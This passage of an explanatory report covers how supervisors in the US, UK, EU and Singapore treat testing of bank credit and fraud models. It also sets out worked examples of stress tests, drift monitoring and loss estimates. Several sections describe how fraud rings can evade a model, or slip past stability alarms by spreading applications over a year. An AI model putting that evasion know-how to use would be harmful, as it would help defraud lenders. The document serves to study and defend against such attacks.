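- Outcomes analysis: the bank compares predictions with what happened.
- Ongoing monitoring: the bank checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

The text doesn't mention deliberate manipulation, data extraction, privacy or stress-testing a model. A diligent validator could cover evasion under conceptual soundness by asking which fields an applicant controls. Outcomes analysis is a poor substitute for a test attack. If a lender makes 5,000 loans and expects 300 defaults, chance alone moves the total by about 17 in a typical year. Thirty fraudsters who beat the model would raise it to 330, which looks like a slightly bad year, and the lender would see the increase only after losing the money.

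Leakage is even harder to fit into the guidance, because a model can predict every outcome correctly and still reveal who was in its training data. The guidance mentions testing on records outside the training sample, which is the closest match. That can expose overfitting, which tends to increase leakage, but it can't show which customers are at risk.

SR 11-7 didn't deal with attackers either, but it encouraged banks to test models with a wide range of inputs, including extreme values, to find where they became unstable or inaccurate. SR 26-2 has no such passage. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

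SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies won't criticise a bank for departing from it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) narrows this to departure "alone". Supervisors can still act against illegal, unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk, according to a footnote in SR 26-2. A bank that lost heavily because nobody had tested its model against fraudsters could therefore face supervisory action.

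### The OCC's framework for generative AI

On 4 November 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework on generative and agentic systems for the agency's examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI. In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that controls should depend on how much harm a system could do and how freely it can act, rather than on how sophisticated it is.

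The framework covers many of the attacks missing from SR 26-2. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026), it names prompt injection, data and model poisoning, model extraction and leakage of sensitive information. It also notes that an AI tool may retain and reproduce customers' information, which is the lender's concern about its assistant. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists adversarial and red-team testing, in which testers play the attacker, among the evidence that examiners may consider. The framework also warns that human review can become ineffective when reviewers approve cases in high volume, a weakness that a fraud ring could exploit by flooding the lender's review queue.

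Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC considers point-in-time validation, such as a single test before launch, potentially inadequate for systems whose answers vary or whose suppliers keep changing them. The framework's four risk tiers suggest where examiners will look first. The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) lists real-time credit decisions in the highest tier, and AI-assisted underwriting and messages that an agent sends to customers in the next. The scoring also depends partly on whether a bank can trace a decision well enough to explain a refusal to the applicant, as US law requires. A US lender therefore can't withhold its reasons to slow down people trying to copy its model.

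None of this is compulsory. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC says the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, and refers banks to the April guidance for other models. A large bank therefore has more official guidance on testing a chatbot against attack than on testing a model that makes lending decisions.

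State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published its own framework for inspecting AI, with questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

More federal guidance may follow. The OCC's spring 2026 risk report listed data poisoning, data privacy and validation among the challenges of advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026). In April the three agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, which would only gather views, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). The FDIC has since asked for comments on its examinations of banks' computer systems, including how it should assess banks' response to AI threats, according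 to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. That request concerns attacks on banks' systems in general, not the validation of their models.

Supervisors are also questioning banks in private. Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that US agencies want to know what limits banks place on AI agents and how they would shut those agents down. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing for better recovery plans. The reported questions concern agents and cyberattacks, so a bank could answer all of them without testing its credit model for evasion.

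### The United Kingdom and Singapore

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations for models in Supervisory Statement SS1/23. The statement took effect on 17 May 2024 for banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models, so a small lender without that permission is outside its scope. Its five principles cover model identification and classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk, but none is about attackers.

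The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is more relevant to the lender because it regulates consumer lending. On 19 October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice with AI. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that firms should stress-test AI systems, keep fallback options and know how far they depend on a single model or supplier. Firms must also include significant AI failures and near-misses in their reports to the FCA. Some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). The FCA made no new rules and regards these duties as part of existing ones, so each firm has to work out what counts as a sufficient stress test.

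The FCA also helps selected firms test AI in use through its AI Live Testing programme. The FCA (2026) chose eight firms for the second round, including Barclays and the credit bureau Experian. Advai, a company that tests AI systems, provides technical help. Bloomberg's *Barclays, Lloyds, UBS Among Banks Picked by UK FCA for AI Tests* (2026) describes controlled tests with real customers. The tests run until the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. The evaluation would be much more useful to other lenders if it included the test methods and failure rates, rather than only lessons about governance, because they would then have a standard for comparison.

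Singapore has gone further towards explicitly expecting all financial institutions to test their AI. In its consultation, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025) proposed that every institution keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by impact, complexity and the firm's reliance on it. It issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026), they cover all forms of AI, and the controls include testing, cybersecurity and monitoring. Firms should meet the sections on oversight and risk assessment from 7 October 2027 and the remaining sections by 7 October 2028.

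The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) adds that credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stricter controls. A firm also remains accountable for a data leak from a chatbot that someone else built. For the lender in this example, that would include leaks from the ready-made language model its assistant runs on.

### Testing a bank's capital and testing its model

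Supervisors have long used the term "stress test" for a different exercise, a capital stress test, in which they describe a bad economy, the bank estimates its losses, and they check whether the bank could survive them. Suppose a lender with 10,000 loans expects 1,000 defaults at £4,000 each. If the scenario raises the default rate from 10% to 18%, losses rise from £4 million to £7.2 million, and the lender needs enough capital to absorb the extra £3.2 million.

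A stress test of the default model would instead check whether it still ranks borrowers correctly in that economy, when the data vendor's feed fails, or when applicants lie. Passing a capital test is not evidence that the model would pass this one. A bank may use the default model to estimate its losses in the capital test. If fraudsters have learned to look like good borrowers, the model will underestimate those losses, and the bank will seem safer than it is.

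### Principles or specific tests

Supporters of broad principles argue that banks differ too much for a single set of tests. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies note that a practice can work at one bank and fail at another that uses the same kind of model for a different purpose. Technology also changes faster than rules, which is why the OCC calls its framework a living document. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners don't have to wait for new rules because they already have tools for checking that AI systems operate safely.

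In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), most of the participating banks and insurers saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, and several praised SS1/23 as pragmatic. They also complained that different rules in different countries raise their costs. As regulated firms, they have an obvious interest in flexible rules. But several also said that the usual approach to validation, which concentrates on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, won't work for generative and agentic systems. They wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring what such systems do, and some asked supervisors to share examples of good and bad practice.

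Critics think this flexibility leaves too much to the banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) makes that complaint about SR 26-2, especially for agentic AI. Computer Weekly's *More finance firms join FCA's AI testing initiative* reports that MPs on the Treasury Committee accused UK regulators of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposes the public to serious harm. The MPs called for AI-specific stress tests, but to prepare for a market shock caused by AI rather than attacks on a single firm's model. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected the accusation and pointed to the Bank's work on current and future risks.

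Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wants US banking agencies to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. She warns that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks have to address those risks even where the agencies offer no guidance.

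Research on evasion shows weaknesses in both a general duty to test robustness and a single official test. Under a general duty, a bank could choose a weak test, like the FraudBench protocol that missed nearly every feasible attack on a loan model, and report a good result. If supervisors instead required tests to use one official attack, lenders could train their models to recognise it, as apparently happened with the credit model trained against the fast gradient sign method.

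Supervisors could avoid much of this by standardising what banks report instead of which attacks they test. A bank would have to state which fields the attacker could change, whether the attack stayed within the business's rules, how many queries it used, and how many members of the training set a privacy attack found at a stated false-positive rate. Testers could still choose new attacks each year, and supervisors could compare results across banks.

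| Rule | Date | What it asks for | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 32 and Opinion 28/2024 | GDPR in force since May 2018; opinion from December 2024 | Regular security testing, where appropriate; evidence that leakage is insignificant before anyone calls a model anonymous | No number for "insignificant" |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring | Testing against thresholds set in advance; protection against poisoning, manipulated inputs and confidentiality attacks | Providers set their own thresholds; fraud detection is exempt |
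| DORA | Since 17 January 2025 | Yearly tests of important systems; threat-led penetration tests for selected firms, normally every three years | No specific duty to attack the model |
| SR 26-2 | Since 17 April 2026 | Conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring; not enforceable | Nothing on manipulation, leakage or stress-testing a model; excludes generative and agentic AI |
| OCC examiner framework | Since 4 November 2026 | Considerations for examiners, including adversarial testing, extraction and leakage; not enforceable | Aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI |
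| SS1/23 | Since 17 May 2024 | Independent validation and control of model risk | No principle on attackers; covers only banks that use their own models for capital |
| FCA practice examples | Since 19 October 2026 | Stress tests and fallback options under existing rules | No standard method or pass mark |
| Singapore's AI guidelines | 7 October 2027 and 7 October 2028 | An inventory and risk assessments first, then testing, monitoring and other controls | Firms decide how much testing is proportionate; more on agentic AI to come after a 2027 consultation |

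## Stress-testing a deployed credit or fraud model

A model that passed every test at launch can fail six months later, because applicants learn what gets a loan approved, data feeds break and the economy changes. A stress test is a planned trial of a model under worse or different conditions than usual. Supervisors leave most of the design to the lender, which has to choose the conditions and decide what counts as a failure.

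### Running the test

1. Fix the version. Record the model, the code that prepares its inputs, the cutoff and the version of every outside data feed. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a later result changed because of a repair or something else.
2. Work on a copy. For tests that need real traffic, run the copy in shadow mode, where it scores every live application but the lender doesn't act on its decisions.
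3. Choose scenarios from the threat model, past incidents and a list of everything the model depends on.
4. Set failure thresholds before anyone sees a result. The lender might act at once on any failure that would cost over £250,000 a year, and within a month on any that would cost over £50,000.
5. Run every scenario on the fixed version, and keep some cases hidden from the developers.
6. Repair the cause with the smallest change that works.
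7. Retest with fresh cases, and repeat the scenarios that the model had already passed.

Shadow mode tests a model on real data feeds, but it can't show how applicants would respond to the model's decisions, because they see only the live model's decisions. A new model can look safe in shadow mode for months because nobody has had a reason to attack it.

A few tests have to go through the live system. The invented applications they use can leave enquiries at the credit bureau, distort the lender's monitoring and end up in the next training set. The lender should tag these applications before the test and delete them afterwards.

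### What each scenario can find

| Scenario | How to run it | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past crisis | Score applications from 2008 or 2020 and compare the scores with the outcomes | Groups whose risk the model underestimates in a recession | New kinds of crisis, and products that didn't exist then |
| Economic scenario | Lower incomes and raise default risk by a set amount | Loans that lose money at the current cutoff | Events that the scenario's designers didn't imagine |
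| Missing or delayed data | Blank, freeze or delay one feed at a time | Gaps that the software fills with harmless-looking values | Wrong values that look normal |
| Shift in who applies | Give one group, such as recent arrivals, twice its usual share of past applications | Groups for which the model predicts badly | Groups with no past records |
| Adaptive manipulation | Let testers revise their applications after each decision | Feasible changes that turn declines into approvals | Attacks beyond the testers' skill, time or query budget |
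| Leakage probes | Query the live website and assistant as an outsider would | Probabilities or private text that the interface shouldn't return; query limits that don't work | What an insider could learn from the model file |
| Shared vendor failure | Switch off the vendor's model, or swap in another version | Whether the lender can work without it | What other lenders and their rejected applicants do |

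Missing data can do more harm than extreme data. Suppose the data vendor's arrears feed fails and the lender's software records zero missed payments for everyone. On the two-field scorecard, an applicant who earns £30,000 and has missed one payment should get a repayment probability of 0.67 and be refused. With zero missed payments recorded, she gets 0.87 and is approved. A range check won't catch this, because zero is an ordinary value.

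Fraud models have less time than credit models to wait for data. If details of a customer's device arrive after two seconds and the model must answer within one, it decides without them, so the tester should delay data feeds as well as cut them off.

A field can also change its meaning while the data feed works normally. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Allison and colleagues, 2023) describes a scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. If a new lender checks the whole population for a marketing campaign, everyone gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's risk has changed.

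### When many lenders share one model

A weakness in a vendor's model affects every lender that uses it. Suppose ten lenders buy the same model and a fraud ring finds a way past it. The ring can use its 300 identities at all ten and take out 3,000 loans, while each lender sees only its own 300. If the vendor withdraws the model, all ten need a replacement on the same day. If nine stop lending, the tenth gets their applicants, including people they would have turned down.

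The lender can use its own copy to test the effect of losing the vendor's model, but only a supervisor, or several lenders working together, can test what happens when everyone who uses the model loses it at once.

The Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of AI in UK financial services in October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of the high-materiality ones. The three largest suppliers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of those supply relationships. Firms rated many of their cloud suppliers as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving one.

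Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that most of the detailed findings come from 105 firms and don't describe the whole sector. These findings also cover every kind of AI, so they don't show how many lenders share a credit model.

### Evidence from the pandemic

The best evidence on how deployed models cope with a sudden shock is a Bank of England survey from August 2020. It covered 32 UK banks, according to Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits*. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports that about 35% of the banks, or roughly 11, said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models. The survey recorded only whether the effect was small or large, so it doesn't show how many more errors the models made.

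Bholat and colleagues think the likely cause was sudden changes in the economy, including higher unemployment and relief for people who couldn't pay their mortgages. Traditional models needed recalibrating too, so the survey isn't evidence that machine learning coped worse than older methods.

The survey also came early, in August 2020, about five months into the pandemic in the UK. Banks could already see that applicants had changed. But default usually means three missed payments within 12 months, according to du Pisanie and colleagues, and most loans made during the pandemic hadn't had time to reach that point.

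Loan outcomes in 2020 were unusual, so replaying that year is a limited stress test. Mortgage relief probably delayed or prevented some defaults. The UK government also guaranteed 100% of Bounce Back Loans, which businesses could get without any check on their creditworthiness. A model that predicts those outcomes well may do badly in a recession without such help.

The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* concluded that banks needed more continuous monitoring and validation instead of relying on static tests.

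### Measuring drift before the defaults arrive

Since the lender can't wait a year to find out whether its model still works, it watches for changes in who applies. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of applicants in each score band now with the share when the lender built the model:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (p_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Here $q_j$ is the original share in band $j$ and $p_j$ is the current one. If two bands move from 50/50 to 60/40, the index is

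$$0.1 \times \ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} + (-0.1) \times \ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} = 0.018 + 0.022 = 0.04$$

Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the population stability index and its usual thresholds to a 1994 book by Lewis. Below 0.10 the lender does nothing, between 0.10 and 0.25 it investigates, and above 0.25 it may have to rebuild the model. If a population starts evenly split between two bands, the index reaches 0.10 when the split shifts to about 66/34 and 0.25 when it shifts to about 74/26.

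These thresholds are not based on financial losses. Suppose 15% of borrowers in the riskier band default and 5% in the safer one. If the share of borrowers in the riskier band rises from 50% to 60%, the overall default rate rises from 10% to 11%. On 10,000 loans that is 100 more defaults, each costing £4,000 in losses and £1,000 in lost earnings. The lender loses £500,000 while the index is still in the range where no action is required.

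The thresholds also ignore sample size. When nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average index of roughly $(B-1)/n$, where $B$ is the number of bands and $n$ the number of applicants. With ten bands and 50 applicants, that is 0.18. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues, the index for a group this small exceeded 0.25 about 24% of the time with no real change.

A targeted attack barely moves the index because the index grows with the square of the change when the change is small. Suppose the lender has ten equal bands and a fraud ring adds 300 applications, all in the best band.

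| When the ring applies | Share of applicants in the best band | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| All in one month | 10% to 16% | 0.03 |
| Evenly over a year | 10% to 10.5% | 0.0003 |

With about 4,200 applicants a month, chance alone would push the index above 0.005 in only one month in a hundred. An alarm at that level would catch the one-month attack but not the slower one. It would also go off for harmless changes, such as more people applying before Christmas. Potgieter and colleagues suggest that a lender choose the largest shift it can tolerate in any band, such as five percentage points, and then set the alarm to suit its sample size.

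Even a well-chosen alarm can't detect a change in how likely the same kinds of people are to repay. If every nurse on £30,000 becomes twice as likely to default, the scores stay the same. du Pisanie and colleagues warn that two fields can shift in opposite directions and leave the average risk unchanged, so the lender should check each field as well as the total score.

The lender can detect changes in repayment sooner by counting borrowers who miss their first payment. This takes weeks instead of a year and should catch fraudsters who never meant to repay, but it will miss a fraud ring that makes a few payments first.

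### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers draw 3,000 applications at random from last year's and the model makes no serious error on any of them. If its true failure rate is $f$, the chance of that result is $(1-f)^{3000}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

The lender can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1% for applications drawn the same way. With 50,000 applications a year, this still allows up to 50 failures.

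A random test doesn't measure how the model handles applications that an attacker has searched for. Suppose one possible application in 100,000 fools the model. A random test of 3,000 applications would find no failures 97% of the time. A fraud ring with a copy of the model can search until it finds such an application and then submit close versions of it under 300 names, almost all of which could succeed.

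The calculation also assumes that the 3,000 trials are independent. Testing 100 slight variations on each of 30 applications is closer to running 30 trials, which would put the limit near 10%. Even 3,000 clean trials with every data feed working don't show how the model would behave with a feed down, so each scenario needs its own set of trials.

For attacks, the report should state how much effort the testers put in instead of a failure rate. "Two testers with a full copy of the model found no feasible attack in ten days" is a weaker claim than "the failure rate is below 0.1%", but the evidence supports it.

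### The December 2025 study of attacks and losses

In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, independent researcher Baviskar (2025) tried to connect attacks on a credit model with financial losses and with the evidence that a bank's risk managers need. Baviskar trained a small neural network on an unnamed credit-default dataset. White-box attacks could move each field by 0.05 standard deviations, or £1,000 of income if incomes have a standard deviation of £20,000.

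| Measure | No attack | One-step attack (FGSM) | Ten-step attack (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.735 | 0.658 | 0.658 |
| Accuracy | 81.3% | 75.6% | 74.3% |
| Average gap between predicted and observed rates | 4.5% | 6.5% | 8.1% |
| Expected loss, in the study's units | 15,071 | 15,833 | 15,841 |

At a budget of 0.10, the AUC fell to about 0.56, close to random guessing. Adversarial training raised the AUC under the ten-step attack only to 0.666, recovering about a tenth of the loss, although the study's abstract calls the recovery substantial. Adversarial training was more effective at narrowing the gap between predicted and observed rates, which fell from 8.1% to about 3%.

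Baviskar calculates expected loss by multiplying each borrower's probability of default by the size of the loan and the share lost. The borrowers and loans stay the same during the attack, so the 5% rise must come from the model's predictions and doesn't mean that the lender would lose 5% more. The attack pushes each prediction away from the truth, making good borrowers look riskier and defaulters look safer. Fraudsters want only the second effect. If many of them succeeded, the predicted loss would fall while the real loss rose.

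The study's formula for the best cutoff also mistakenly swaps the costs of the two errors. With the lender's costs, the formula would mean declining only people with more than an 80% chance of default, when the correct cutoff is 20%. Baviskar's program finds cutoffs by comparing costs directly, so the mistake shouldn't affect the results.

The program produces confidence intervals, tables of costs at each cutoff and files that auditors can check as evidence for governance. It also compares the model's explanation of each decision before and after an attack. Baviskar suggests that explanations often change before accuracy falls. If so, the lender could notice an attack without waiting for borrowers to default. But this comparison requires the unmanipulated version of each application, and in live use the lender has only the version that the applicant sent.

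Baviskar acknowledges that the study tested mainly one type of model and checked each field separately, without rules linking the fields. An attack that had to follow the lender's rules might do less damage.

*Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025), a companion study, tests whether attacks do more harm during economic stress. Baviskar trained one boosted-tree model on Lending Club loans from calm periods in 2014 and 2015, and another on loans from periods when the stock market was volatile. The same attack lowered the first model's AUC by 0.045 and the second's by 0.088, so Baviskar concludes that stress nearly doubles the damage.

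Other measures from the same test don't support this. Accuracy fell by 40 points in the calm model and 38 in the other, and predicted losses rose by $334 and $320 a loan. At a cutoff that flagged the riskiest tenth of loans, missed defaults rose by about the same amount in both.

Both of Baviskar's models also had an AUC of 1.0 before the attack, which is implausible for predicting default. They probably used fields recorded after the outcome, such as money recovered from defaulters. The "stress" was mild, with a default rate of 18.2% against 17.4%. And because each model was trained and tested in the same conditions, the study can't show how a model trained in calm conditions performs in a crisis, which is what a lender needs to know.

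### Published tests of live models

Neither of Baviskar's studies tested a deployed model. FraudBench and the other published attacks on credit models also relied on public datasets, so they can show which weaknesses are possible but not how often those weaknesses occur at real lenders.

No bank or supervisor appears to have published the failure rate of a live credit model under attack in 2025 or 2026. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) comes closest, with examples of good and poor practice drawn partly from the regulator's live-testing programme. According to National Law Review, one firm tested AI-written complaint replies on a sample of consumers before using them. The Paypers reports that other firms didn't adapt their monitoring when their systems changed.

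Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, told MPs that the Bank of England was studying economic scenarios linked to AI and working to include AI in a different kind of stress test, covering cyber and operational resilience. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank's 2027 resilience test will cover threats from advanced AI, with an emphasis on cyber incidents and disrupted services.

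### Turning failures into money

The lender can estimate its own losses by counting the decisions that change and multiplying by what each one costs. Suppose 10,000 of its 50,000 applications a year become loans. 9,000 borrowers repay, earning it £1,000 each, and 1,000 default, costing it £4,000 each, so its profit before overheads is £5 million.

| Failure | Loans affected | Calculation | Loss |
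|---|---|---|---|
| Arrears feed missing for two weeks | 200 wrongly approved, of whom 67% repay | 66 × £4,000 − 134 × £1,000 | £130,000 |
| Applicants manipulate their forms | 2.5% of 4,000 correct declines become approvals | 100 × £4,000 | £400,000 |
| Recession with the cutoff unchanged | 2,000 loans that now lose money | 2,000 × £300 | £600,000 |
| Fraud ring with 300 identities | 300 loans of £10,000, with nothing repaid | 300 × £10,000 | £3 million |

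The second row shows a worst case for that attack, in which every declined defaulter tries the best available manipulation. The ring's loans cost more than ordinary defaults because ordinary defaulters usually repay part of what they borrowed.

In the recession, everyone's log-odds of repayment fall by 0.7. This raises the default rate from 10% to about 18% and cuts profit from £5 million to about £1 million. A higher cutoff could have prevented only part of the drop in profit. The lender breaks even on a borrower with an 80% chance of repaying, and in the recession only borrowers who scored 0.89 or more still have at least that chance. The 2,000 borrowers who scored between 0.80 and 0.89 now repay about 74% of the time, and the lender loses about £300 on each.

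The ring's 300 loans would lower the model's accuracy on the year's loans by only about three percentage points but cut profit by 60%.

### Choosing a response

Tighter limits work fastest, but they cost money if the alarm is false. Raising the cutoff to 0.89 saves £600,000 in the recession. In a normal year, the same 2,000 borrowers would repay about 85% of the time and earn the lender £250 each, so turning them away costs £500,000. On these figures, the lender should raise the cutoff only if it thinks the chance of a recession is above about 45%.

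A limit aimed at one kind of attack can be much cheaper than a general one. Suppose that once 20 recent borrowers have named the same small employer, the lender holds any new loan to an applicant who names it. A fraud ring that invents one employer can then take £200,000 instead of £3 million. Honest staff of a growing firm would face a delay. A ring could also invent more employers, though making each one convincing takes effort.

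Human review suits failures that affect a small, recognisable group. It wouldn't work for the missing arrears feed, because reviewers can't tell which applicants have missed a payment. The queue would also be too long, since the lender normally reviews about 19 applications a week and the fault affects 100.

A simpler fallback rule is better there. The lender can treat every missing arrears record as one missed payment, approve only people who would still pass, and ask the rest to wait until the feed returns. On the two-field scorecard, applicants would need to earn at least £43,700 to pass. Stopping all lending for two weeks would cost about £190,000 in profit if the applicants went elsewhere, which is more than the fault itself would cost. Any fallback must work without the vendor whose feed or model has failed, and the lender should test it regularly by switching it on.

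Retraining is the slowest response because the lender needs new outcomes, and most take a year to arrive. If it retrains sooner, recent loans that will later default are still labeled good, including loans to a fraud ring that has made its first few payments. Repeated retraining on the same customers also weakens the privacy guarantee. With an ε of 2 each month, the total could reach 24 in a year by simple addition. Each new version also needs its own membership test.

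### When teams train to the test

A team that faces the same stress test every quarter will get better at that test, even if nobody means to cheat. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* found that training helped most against the kind of attack used in training. A lender that repeated one attack every quarter could therefore see steady improvement while remaining vulnerable to other attacks.

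Repeated attempts also weaken the 3,000-trial result. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing with no failures. If a team submits 20 versions that are all this bad, and the testers draw fresh applications each time, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

The report should therefore say how many versions the team tried.

The lender can give its developers half of the scenarios to practise on and have someone outside the team keep the other half secret. Once the testers have used a secret scenario, they add it to the practice set and write a new one to replace it. For manipulation tests, the testers should know what the last repair changed and try to get around it, since a fraud ring whose applications suddenly stop working will also look for a way around the repair.
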